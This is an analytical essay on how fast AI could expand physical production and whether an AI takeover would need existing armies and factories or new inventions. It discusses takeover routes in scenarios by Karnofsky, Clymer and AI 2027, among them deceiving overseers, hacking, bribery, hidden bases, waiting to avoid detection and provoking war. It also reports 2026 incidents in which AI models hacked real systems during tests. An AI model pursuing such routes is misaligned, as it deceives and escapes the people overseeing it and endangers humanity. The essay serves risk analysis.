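One of their own examples shows how faster research might matter even if production stayed slow. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Kelly would dispute the assumed tenfold speed-up, because engineers in this field have to test equipment at sea. Still, slow production can also be a problem for the defender. The first Columbia-class submarine is already at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery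 date, according to GAO, and the Navy could not quickly replace the fleet if somebody learned to find it.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the armed forces absorb it. An AI that commanded its own machines would not have to retrain officers or rewrite their doctrine, but it would need enough machines to replace an army, and the factories and power to keep them working.

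## Estimates of how fast AI could expand physical production

An AI that needed its own machines, factories and power stations would have to wait while people or robots built them, and hardly anyone has tried to calculate how long that would take. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, says forecasters have thought hard about how good AIs might become, but not about how hard particular technologies would be to build. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch's researchers find it plausible that AIs will far surpass human experts soon after they take over AI research, but they don't think anyone has shown that such AIs could build nanotechnology in two years.

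One proposed method has three steps. A researcher defines a specific technology concretely, states assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimates how long those AIs would need to build it or what resources they would use. The estimate can assume AIs that are less than superintelligent. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, anyone who still expected nanotechnology soon would have to say which further ability would make it possible.

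Studies of this kind have sometimes worked. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying signals around the world by satellite about 19 years before anyone could do it reliably. Epoch's researchers admit that they chose successful examples to make the point, and that the failures might look much worse.

### A solar power system that copies itself

Epoch could think of only one public example of its method, by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy). In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, he asks how fast a power system could grow if robots did all the work. The main quantity is the payback time, which is how long the system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If all of that energy goes into building more of the same system, then

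*shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time*

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With today's solar panels, and counting everything that goes into them, Binder's payback time is about 1.6 years, so the power supply could not double in less than about 13 months.

His own design gives up durability. Today's panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass protects them for that long. Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, is held to the ground by steel staples, and has to last only one year. Batteries made mostly from iron ore store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the payback time is about ten days, which would allow a doubling every week. Including the energy and time needed to build the factories that make the parts raises the doubling time to 16 days. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month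 across four versions of the design, with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain.

At 16 days per doubling, a one-gigawatt solar field, about the capacity of a large power station, could grow to 18,000 gigawatts in seven and a half months. That is roughly all the power humanity now uses. The panels would cover at least 450,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sweden.

Binder answers part of Epoch's question by showing that the need for energy would not stop production from doubling in weeks. But he allows for "decades of engineering advances", so he estimates how fast a finished technology could spread, not how long AIs would take to develop it. Nobody yet makes his type of solar cell on a large scale. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Confirming that it can would take a year-long test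 or a faster one that researchers could trust, so Kelly's objection still applies to development. Binder also thinks that robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, may limit growth more than energy does.

### How much faster research could go

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimates the speed of research instead. He starts from the economic idea of marginal return, the extra output from adding a little more of one input. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

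He names five things that might limit a very intelligent AI:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a superb mind could predict them only slightly better than people can.
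- People impose constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei therefore accepts most of Kelly's premises and rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. But he expects AIs to find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. He predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

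Amodei's educated guess is that AI could speed up progress in biology about tenfold. He argues that more than half of all progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and he thinks many more talented people could make them ten times as often. If the same speed-up applied to nanotechnology, titotal's guess of at least 60 years for Drexler's machines would fall to at least six.

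Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* replies that biology lacks the high-quality datasets a superintelligence would need, and that Amodei mostly passes over the general tools required to collect them. Amodei partly anticipates this objection, because the AI he describes designs and directs experiments and could therefore gather its own data, though only as fast as the biological processes in cells allow.

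William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate a similar speed-up using a different method in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once AIs match human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the projected growth is still about a thousand times greater. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

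The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this argument because it assumes that ten times more thinking can make up for physical delays, which Kelly denies. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AIs could reuse old data, simulate more, and plan each experiment extremely well. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while particle physics stalled. This is true, but a high average doesn't help an AI that needs a particular device from a slow field.

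They illustrate the speed-up by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast, with the Manhattan Project dropping its first bomb three months after it began. A planner with perfect knowledge would still have needed about 22 months, by the estimate in the previous section. Finishing in three months would also have required building the reactors and plants many times faster.

### Robots that build robots

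Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, divides the expansion of physical production into three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras, which raises physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Nanotechnology comes last, when ordinary machines have reached their limits. Yudkowsky's scenario instead puts nanotechnology before large-scale industry, though Forethought allows that AIs might develop nanotechnology early.

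Forethought estimates in two ways how long the robot population would first take to double. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, machines could produce their own value in new machines in about two years, and better management by AIs might cut this to one. The second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but including the new factories the robots would need raises the estimate to about a year. The note's main text puts the first doublings at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

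Binder makes a more thorough estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. He uses US government data on what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one owns. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, electricity and machinery, and machine makers buy steel. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour and that there is no other new technology. He calculates that the whole system could double in between nine months and 1.2 years at the fastest, including construction delays.

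Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and that extra factories would be useless without workers to run them. A $30,000 robot that replaced workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Robots would therefore add little to the cost of a factory, and the economy could put most of its output into building more factories.

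But the yearly doubling applies only once the economy is organised around machine production. Binder expects the first doubling of overall output, starting from today's factories, to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If people consumed half of the automated economy's output, that output would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the shortest doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

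Readers of *Part 1* were most sceptical about computer chips. One argued that even huge spending might not quickly expand an industry with such complexity and long lead times. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not investigated the matter in detail. A more general objection came from someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. They commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This criticism seems fair, because he assumes from the start that machines can do every job.

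### Ten doublings

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, gives the latest count of industrial robots. Factories had 5 million of them in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before. To multiply this stock by a thousand, to 5 billion, takes about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. The time depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

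| How the stock grows | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 9 percent a year, as in 2025 | 80 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years |
| Doubling in a year at first, then twice as fast after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months |

The accelerating case is based on Forethought's interpretation of past industries. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The thousandfold increase would take two years if one doubling were enough and seven and a half years if it took five.

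Each doubling requires as many new robots as already exist. In the last of ten yearly doublings, factories would have to make 2.5 billion robots, about 4,000 times as many as they installed in 2025 and more than 25 times the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year. With monthly doublings, they would have to make that many in a month. The federation expects installations to rise only from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year. Most of today's robots are arms that repeat programmed movements and can't build copies of themselves.

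### Weak links

Many economists expect much slower growth than Binder does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit output, just as the parts that don't improve limit the whole in Amdahl's law. This holds if more of one thing is a fairly poor substitute for another. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

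Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's projections that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing 13 percent a year by 2040, a rate that would double it in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones will consider.

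Binder measures physical output, while economists measure its value at market prices, so these figures are not directly comparable with his. If robots made machines almost free, physical output could rise sharply while measured growth stayed modest. The physical quantity matters more for an AI that needed drones or power stations.

The two sides also agree more than their forecasts suggest. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Binder considers a case in which people still have to do one task in twenty. The workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Amdahl's law gives the same twentyfold limit when 95 percent of the work becomes almost instant. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able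 to do nearly everything.

Theoretical models can't settle how fast AI could expand physical production. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys several models in which bottlenecks restrain growth, and one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite them if automation spreads fast enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, so people remain necessary however much computing power there is. That conclusion follows from the assumption, and only progress in robotics can show whether any such task exists.

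Jones adds that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link, for example by hacking the financial system. Weak links may therefore delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward. An AI would need every link to work in order to build up a large industry, but not to cause damage.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think people and organisations will slow it down more than physics will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a new AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting those products into wide use (diffusion). Diffusion takes longest, because firms have to reorganise their work, train staff and deal with regulators. Electricity barely showed up in productivity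 statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged the whole factory.

Binder replies that slow diffusion can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled employees than like cars or trains, because they could fit into existing jobs. People have also taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the Internet. But using a chatbot requires very little reorganisation, so the rapid spread of generative AI is weak evidence of how soon factories will run without people. The electrical example is a closer comparison, since the automated economy Binder describes also needs new factories.

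Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest as long as people decide what to adopt. An AI that already controlled its own factories could redesign them without persuading managers or retraining staff. But people would first have to hand over a great deal of machinery, or the AI would have to take it.

### Flies, algae and nanomachines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates how fast robots could eventually double in number, based on how fast animals do. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, while rats take about six weeks, so the paper suggests that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks. It describes this as an upper bound on their speed, but a reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. Epoch's researchers worry instead that the comparison overstates the speed.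 They accept that flies show physical things can double very quickly, but call the comparison weak evidence about machines because other people can choose other animals.

The comparison is incomplete because a fruit fly eats sugar and yeast that other organisms have already made. Its doubling time therefore covers only the last step of a long supply chain. The doubling time for a robot factory would also have to include the time needed to expand the mines, smelters and power stations that supply it.

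Algae are a better test because they build themselves from light, air, water and dissolved minerals. Binder notes that the fastest double every couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances, so he concludes that nothing like algae could power a real economy. Their speed also depends on their small size. Doubling a cube's width halves its surface area per unit of volume, so a factory building 100 metres across has a hundred-millionth as much surface per unit of volume as a cell a thousandth of a millimetre across. The factory therefore needs roads and pipes to bring in what an alga can absorb through its surface.

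Molecular machines share this advantage. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe kinesins, proteins that carry cargo inside nerve cells and take up to 200 steps a second. But each step is about eight billionths of a metre long, so a kinesin would need a week to walk one metre. Binder similarly argues that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face much the same costs as his solar-powered system, and would still take weeks to double. He can't rule out doublings in several days if the machines did everything locally.

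Supporters of nanotechnology have suggested far higher speeds. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine in a bottle of suitable chemicals that copied itself in 1,000 seconds, which would produce over 68 billion machines in ten hours. Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria would be more limited because they would have to live on air and sunlight. If such a machine were a solid cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide, turned a fifth of the sunlight falling on it into useful work, and needed 100 megajoules to build each kilogram, it would take about two and a half hours just to collect the energy for one copy. This assumes a sunny place and averages over day and night. The machine would copy itself no faster than the fastest algae, although a flatter one could be faster.

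The figure of 100 megajoules comes from Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), which considers nanomachines that convert all living matter into copies of themselves. Freitas calculated that their waste heat would make them detectable if they worked too fast. Machines that kept the extra warming to about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. This limit applies to consuming the whole biosphere, but a weapon that only had to reach every human could weigh far less and give off far less heat.

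Biological doubling times are a better guide to how fast a microscopic weapon could multiply than to how fast an industrial economy could grow, because the weapon would not have to make steel or carry power across a continent. But algae already have the machinery to copy themselves, so their doubling time doesn't indicate how long an AI would take to make the first diamondoid machine. Nobody has published an estimate of that using Epoch's method.

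## Whether takeover would need existing or automated forces

An AI needs force to overcome opposition, and that force must come either from new inventions or from armies, weapons and factories that already exist. If the first diamondoid machine, or any other decisive invention, would take an AI years of experiments, new inventions would take too long. It seems to follow that an AI could take over only with capacity that people have already built or automated.

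Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, has argued for much of this. In a 2023 essay for his newsletter Understanding AI, he wrote that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review in the same newsletter of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence and that its makers can't reliably give it the aims they want, but he doubts that it would then become powerful enough to kill everyone. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which merges understanding with acting.

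Lee cites Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War but gained little political power. They also relied on governments to enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. This is good evidence that knowledge needs resources behind it, but weaker evidence about an AI that wanted power, because these scientists weren't trying to seize power and couldn't make a million copies of themselves.

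### Three tasks

Much of the disagreement comes from treating takeover as a single achievement when it has several parts. An AI would have to defeat resistance, or prevent it from forming, and then stay in control. If it meant to do without people, it would also have to be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep its electricity supply, chips and machines running without human labour.

| Task | What it requires | How far physical bottlenecks obstruct it |
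|---|---|---|
| Defeating resistance | Enough weapons, allies or influence to stop organised opposition | A lot if the AI must build its own forces, but little if it already commands forces or nobody resists |
| Holding power | Continued obedience from officials, soldiers and workers, or machines to replace them | Little while people cooperate, but a lot if machines must replace them |
| Self-sufficiency | Robots, power stations, mines and chip factories that run without people | A lot, probably for years, unless people have already automated them |

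The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why an AI's need for robots depends on its goal. An AI could kill everyone without robots, but it would destroy itself too, since nobody would be left to run its power supply. It could also rule the world without robots by making people work for it. It would need an independent robotic economy only if it wanted to rule a world without humans.

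Takeover here means lasting control over humanity, which doesn't require an AI to be self-sufficient on the first day. An AI that kept people alive and working could take control long before machines could replace them. The physical bottlenecks are most severe for replacing human workers, which is the task an AI could most easily put off.

### Taking power through people

People often gain power without defeating anyone in battle. In a discussion under his 2025 essay *Foom and Doom*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes noted that Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with merely human intelligence and charisma, and asked why an AI couldn't do the same. A reader replied that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, already held a powerful post as General Secretary, and made and broke alliances when it suited him. The reader added that Stalin didn't have to create a civilization from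 nothing, because others had already dealt with the logistics. The reader expects a successful AI takeover to look much like Stalin's rise, so the two disagree more about how long it would take than about the method.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such a takeover in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops an AI called Agent-5 that secretly has its own aims. By December 2027 it advises members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders. It could try an open coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it works through ordinary politics. It gives excellent advice, trades favours, and never lets its overseers see evidence that would alarm them.

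Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. They think their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The officials in the story already want to trust the AI because they fear losing a race with China. This makes the persuasion more believable, but it also makes the outcome depend on a particular political situation.

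The scenario's timeline fits poorly with the view that takeover requires an army. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the large build-up of robots comes later. In December 2027, Agent-5 has no forces of its own, but people who command forces trust it.

Lee doubts that even a very clever AI could manage society so well. He argues that elections, wars and cultural change are too complex for anyone to predict fully, so a superintelligence would often be surprised. He is probably right, but politicians can succeed despite often being surprised. An AI would need to do better than its opponents over many attempts. It would also need to avoid any mistake that exposed it, which may be harder.

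Money is another way to get help. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of it within days or weeks, and then hire, bribe, threaten or trick people all over the world. One of Lee's readers similarly noted that people already earn money remotely and could use it to hire workers in cities they never visit.

Lee answered by imagining an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asking how it would build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory would also need many skilled workers, some of whom would work out what they were making and report it. Building factories on a remote island would first require ports and an airport, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Many small workshops might stay secret, but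 Lee thinks they could produce only small arms, and that a global war would require heavier equipment.

This is a strong argument against secretly building a first-rate army from nothing, but it is much weaker against an AI that uses its money to gain influence over an existing army. Other readers suggested that an AI could misdirect warehouses or mapping services, since people already follow instructions from those systems. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to ruling the world, and nobody in the exchange explained how.

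Persuasion, politics and bribery are largely consistent with the conclusion that an AI would need existing capacity, because they all work by gaining the use of existing institutions. But they make that conclusion less informative. If "capacity" includes every official an AI might win over, the conclusion is almost certainly true but rules out very little. The narrower claim that an AI would need weapons and robots under its direct command would rule out much more, but *AI 2027* gives a fairly plausible story in which that claim is false.

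### Hacking and the incidents of 2026

An AI that could break into computers might not need to persuade anyone. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be able to hack "basically every computer system in the world", because even the best human hacking groups can't reliably keep one another out.

AI models have already broken into real outside computer systems during testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did this during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the Internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt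 to hide their actions. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These incidents make it hard to argue that an AI would be confined to the computers its owners gave it. They also raise doubts about supervision, because the companies had not intended any of this. They don't show that the models wanted power. The Claude models were doing the kind of task they had been given, in what they had been told was a simulation.

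Access to a company's computers would not give an AI control of armed force. Armed forces keep many of their most important systems on separate networks and have procedures for checking orders. Most weapons need people to fuel, load, move and repair them, and those people can refuse an order or call someone to query it. An intruder may also lose access as soon as the owners notice and disconnect the machine. To command an army by hacking, an AI would have to keep control of many systems at once, while the people using them either obeyed or didn't realise anything was wrong.

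*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, imagines a less demanding use of hacking. An AI plants false intelligence that convinces the United States that China will soon invade Taiwan, and China that the United States is about to strike its AI supply chains. It then impersonates a commander and orders an American ship to strike. The two countries use up most of their long-range missiles on each other within two weeks. The AI thus uses existing weapons for its own purpose without taking command of either military. However, the nuclear war it hoped for doesn't happen, because officials become suspicious of how the fighting began.

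The gap between digital access and physical force will shrink as armies automate. If software flies the drones and drives the vehicles, an intruder has fewer people to get past.

### Weapons that people already know how to make

The choice between new inventions and existing armies also leaves out known weapons of mass destruction. An AI wouldn't have to invent nuclear or biological weapons, and it might not need a large force to use them.

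RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether AI could cause human extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). It concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself, but could do considerable damage if it had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

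*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American, explains a study he co-wrote that sets out four conditions for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as its goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and survive without people to maintain it. Vermeer and his colleagues include the last condition because a few scattered survivors would be enough to prevent extinction, so the AI would have to keep working after society had collapsed.

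The study is only partly reassuring about takeover, because extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. A nuclear war could destroy most of the world's governments and still leave many people alive. In an online discussion of the study, one critic noted that its case for humanity surviving a nuclear war rests mainly on the conclusion that a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone.

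Mass killing is also a poor way to gain control. If an AI shares a power grid with its victims, making them too ill to run the grid would harm the AI too, so its threats would be less credible. In Clymer's story, the AI sets the great powers against each other partly because it worries that submarine crews and fighter pilots would survive a biological attack and destroy its young industry.

Clymer also takes the thinkism objection seriously. His AI has to develop a new biological weapon, and he writes that its biggest bottleneck is the days spent waiting for experiments. The AI simulates what it can, runs thousands of tests in parallel, and employs human laboratory staff who believe they are working for an ordinary start-up. The work takes about four months. The story therefore combines the two routes, since the AI invents a new weapon but also uses existing laboratories, workers and armies.

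Clymer admits that four months is a guess. He was 22 and hadn't studied biology seriously since high school, and he warns that his guesses about such a conflict are probably "wildly off". His story shows that someone can accept that experiments are slow and still describe a takeover within two years, but it gives little reason to believe that this particular weapon could be ready so soon.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025) that people might also have better defences by then. In *AI 2027*, medicine advances very quickly before the AI attacks in 2030. Buterin finds it implausible that people would still have no wearable device to protect them from infections and poisons if AI had already cured cancer and ageing by January 2029. He also expects better local manufacturing to make communities less dependent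 on global supply chains. He accepts that his biological arguments don't cover some weapons, such as mosquito-sized drones.

Buterin is right that a scenario shouldn't speed up only the attacker's technology. But in *AI 2027* the system doing most of the research is also the one planning the attack, and it could leave weaknesses in any defences it designed. His argument is much stronger if people have other AIs they can trust.

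### When slow is too slow

An invention that takes five years is too slow only if somebody stops the AI before then. An AI might wait, as Agent-5 and Clymer's AI both do for as long as they think waiting is useful.

Waiting carries a risk that is easy to calculate. If people have a constant chance *q* of discovering the AI's plans each month, the chance that it stays hidden for *n* months is

*(1 − q)^n*

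If the risk of detection is 5 percent a month, the AI has about a 54 percent chance of staying hidden for one year, 29 percent for two years and 5 percent for five. At 1 percent a month, its chance of staying hidden for five years rises to about 55 percent. Nobody knows the real risk, and it would change over time, but even a small monthly risk makes a long secret programme of experiments unattractive.

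An AI that delays its takeover risks more than discovery, because its company may replace it with a newer model that has different aims, or a rival may build a stronger AI. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI that took over a single country would need time to build up its industry, and that other AIs could take over other countries in the meantime. The reader who debated Byrnes thinks such delays make safety measures considerably more useful. If an AI can't survive outside its maker's data centres, people can concentrate on watching it there and might also be able to make deals with it.

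An AI that people trusted could wait much more easily, because it could do its research openly, in laboratories that people paid for, and call it medicine or defence. It might then produce the invention, but only because people had given it laboratories, robots and years to work. In those years, people could also automate more of their factories and armies, so the AI might no longer need the invention to take over.

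### If people hand over their armies and factories

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, makes the best-known case for takeover without superintelligence in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes AIs that are only about as capable as humans and asks how many there would be. Developing an AI takes far more computing than running one copy, so whoever develops it can use the same computers to run a great many copies:

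*copies for one year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy needs for a year*

Karnofsky uses a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra to estimate that there would be several hundred million copies of such an AI if it arrived around 2036. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The number of copies is proportional to the computing needed for training, so an AI trained with a hundredth as much would have only a few million copies, other things being equal. *AI 2027* imagines 300,000 copies of an earlier model working at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to roughly 15 million people.

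Karnofsky recognizes that these AI workers would have no bodies. He suggests that they would first secure an "AI headquarters", a base where nobody could switch them off. Human allies could rent the buildings and servers, or the AIs could deceive a company into thinking that its computers were doing the company's work. From this base, the AIs could earn money, recruit more people, build military equipment, and look for ways to take control of other people's weapons. Lee's objections about permits and suspicious workers apply to much of this plan.

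Besides the headquarters scenario, Karnofsky expects that people will by default put AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including in cars, robots, drones and military aircraft. The AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people do before a revolution. He cites Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which describes influence-seeking AIs spreading through society in this way until a crisis causes many of them to fail at once and people cannot recover. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued in interviews that once machines make up the army and the police, they could carry out a coup that no human soldiers would be in a position to stop.

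*AI 2027* ends in much the same way. The United States uses its AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots, and the AI attacks only once there are enough of them. In a passage about 2029, reposted in Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027*, everyone knows that the AIs would completely overpower humanity if they turned against it, but people trust them more with each week that passes without incident. The thinkism objection has little force here, because people build the robots openly over years and the AI doesn't need a secret invention. The speed of the build-up and the weapon the AI finally uses are still open to question.

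In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo likewise describes physical embodiment and infrastructure as the main bottleneck once AGI exists in data centres. He agrees with the sceptics on this, even though he is among those who most expect a fast takeover. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* also treats automating the economy as the hard part, but argues that rival powers would do it themselves for fear of falling behind.

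Yudkowsky and Soares took a similar approach in If Anyone Builds It. They explain in the supplement that they deliberately left any general ability to build things atom by atom out of the book's takeover story. In the story, an escaped AI works through human helpers and then spreads a disease, which makes people more dependent on AI and robots.

Even so, the book does include some fast invention. Lee quotes its "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. He thinks this conflicts with the book's claim that evolution and AI training produce systems too complex for anyone to predict in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that designing a few reliable organisms is easier than predicting how evolution will turn out, so the two claims don't strictly contradict each other. But Lee is right that living things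 would probably surprise even a superintelligence, and that it would need experiments to find out how.

A closely related argument concerns takeover by people instead of AIs. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought ask whether a small group could use AI to seize power. Past plotters needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, so a coup could fail if enough of them refused. Machines that did the same jobs would remove this check, especially if they were built to be loyal to one leader. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. The evidence about coups is relevant to both, because an army that can't refuse an unlawful order from a general may not be able to refuse one from an AI that has replaced the general.

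Lee accepts much of this. He told a reader it was "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, but admits that people may lack the foresight to do so. He therefore disagrees with Karnofsky less than he seems to. He mainly denies that an AI could quickly take control of a world that people still run, and Karnofsky expects people to stop running much of it.

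One reader objected that Lee's policy would be very expensive because it would give up much of what AI and robots could produce. Others discussed banning dexterous robots, or requiring a human operator on site for every ten or so robots. A ban on dexterous robots would be easier to enforce internationally, because an inspector can check for skilful hands more easily than for a wireless connection. Either rule would slow an AI's path to self-sufficiency, but countries in a military race would have strong reasons to break it.

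Lee's better argument is that people could use AIs against each other. A person playing chess against a computer can follow the advice of another copy of the same program and win about half the time. He expects rival companies to match any leading AI within months, so a rogue AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best one. In reply to a similar objection, Karnofsky argues that a balance of power does not help if AIs everywhere cooperate against humans, but his post simply assumes that they would. In Clymer's story, other AIs do warn people about the dangerous one, and officials ignore the warnings because they come from competitors. If people listened, Lee's defence could work well, at least until the leading AI was far ahead.

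### Could a few robots rebuild industry?

Byrnes and his reader argued longest about what would happen after an AI attacked. The reader believed many discussions of AI risk quietly assume a superintelligence would find logistics easy. In his view, taking power from people would wreck the trade and industry that keep AIs running, unless the AI had already automated the economy or developed something like nanotechnology. He expected the AI's machines to fail within weeks or months. He also guessed that AIs that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could sustain robot production, because they would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone.

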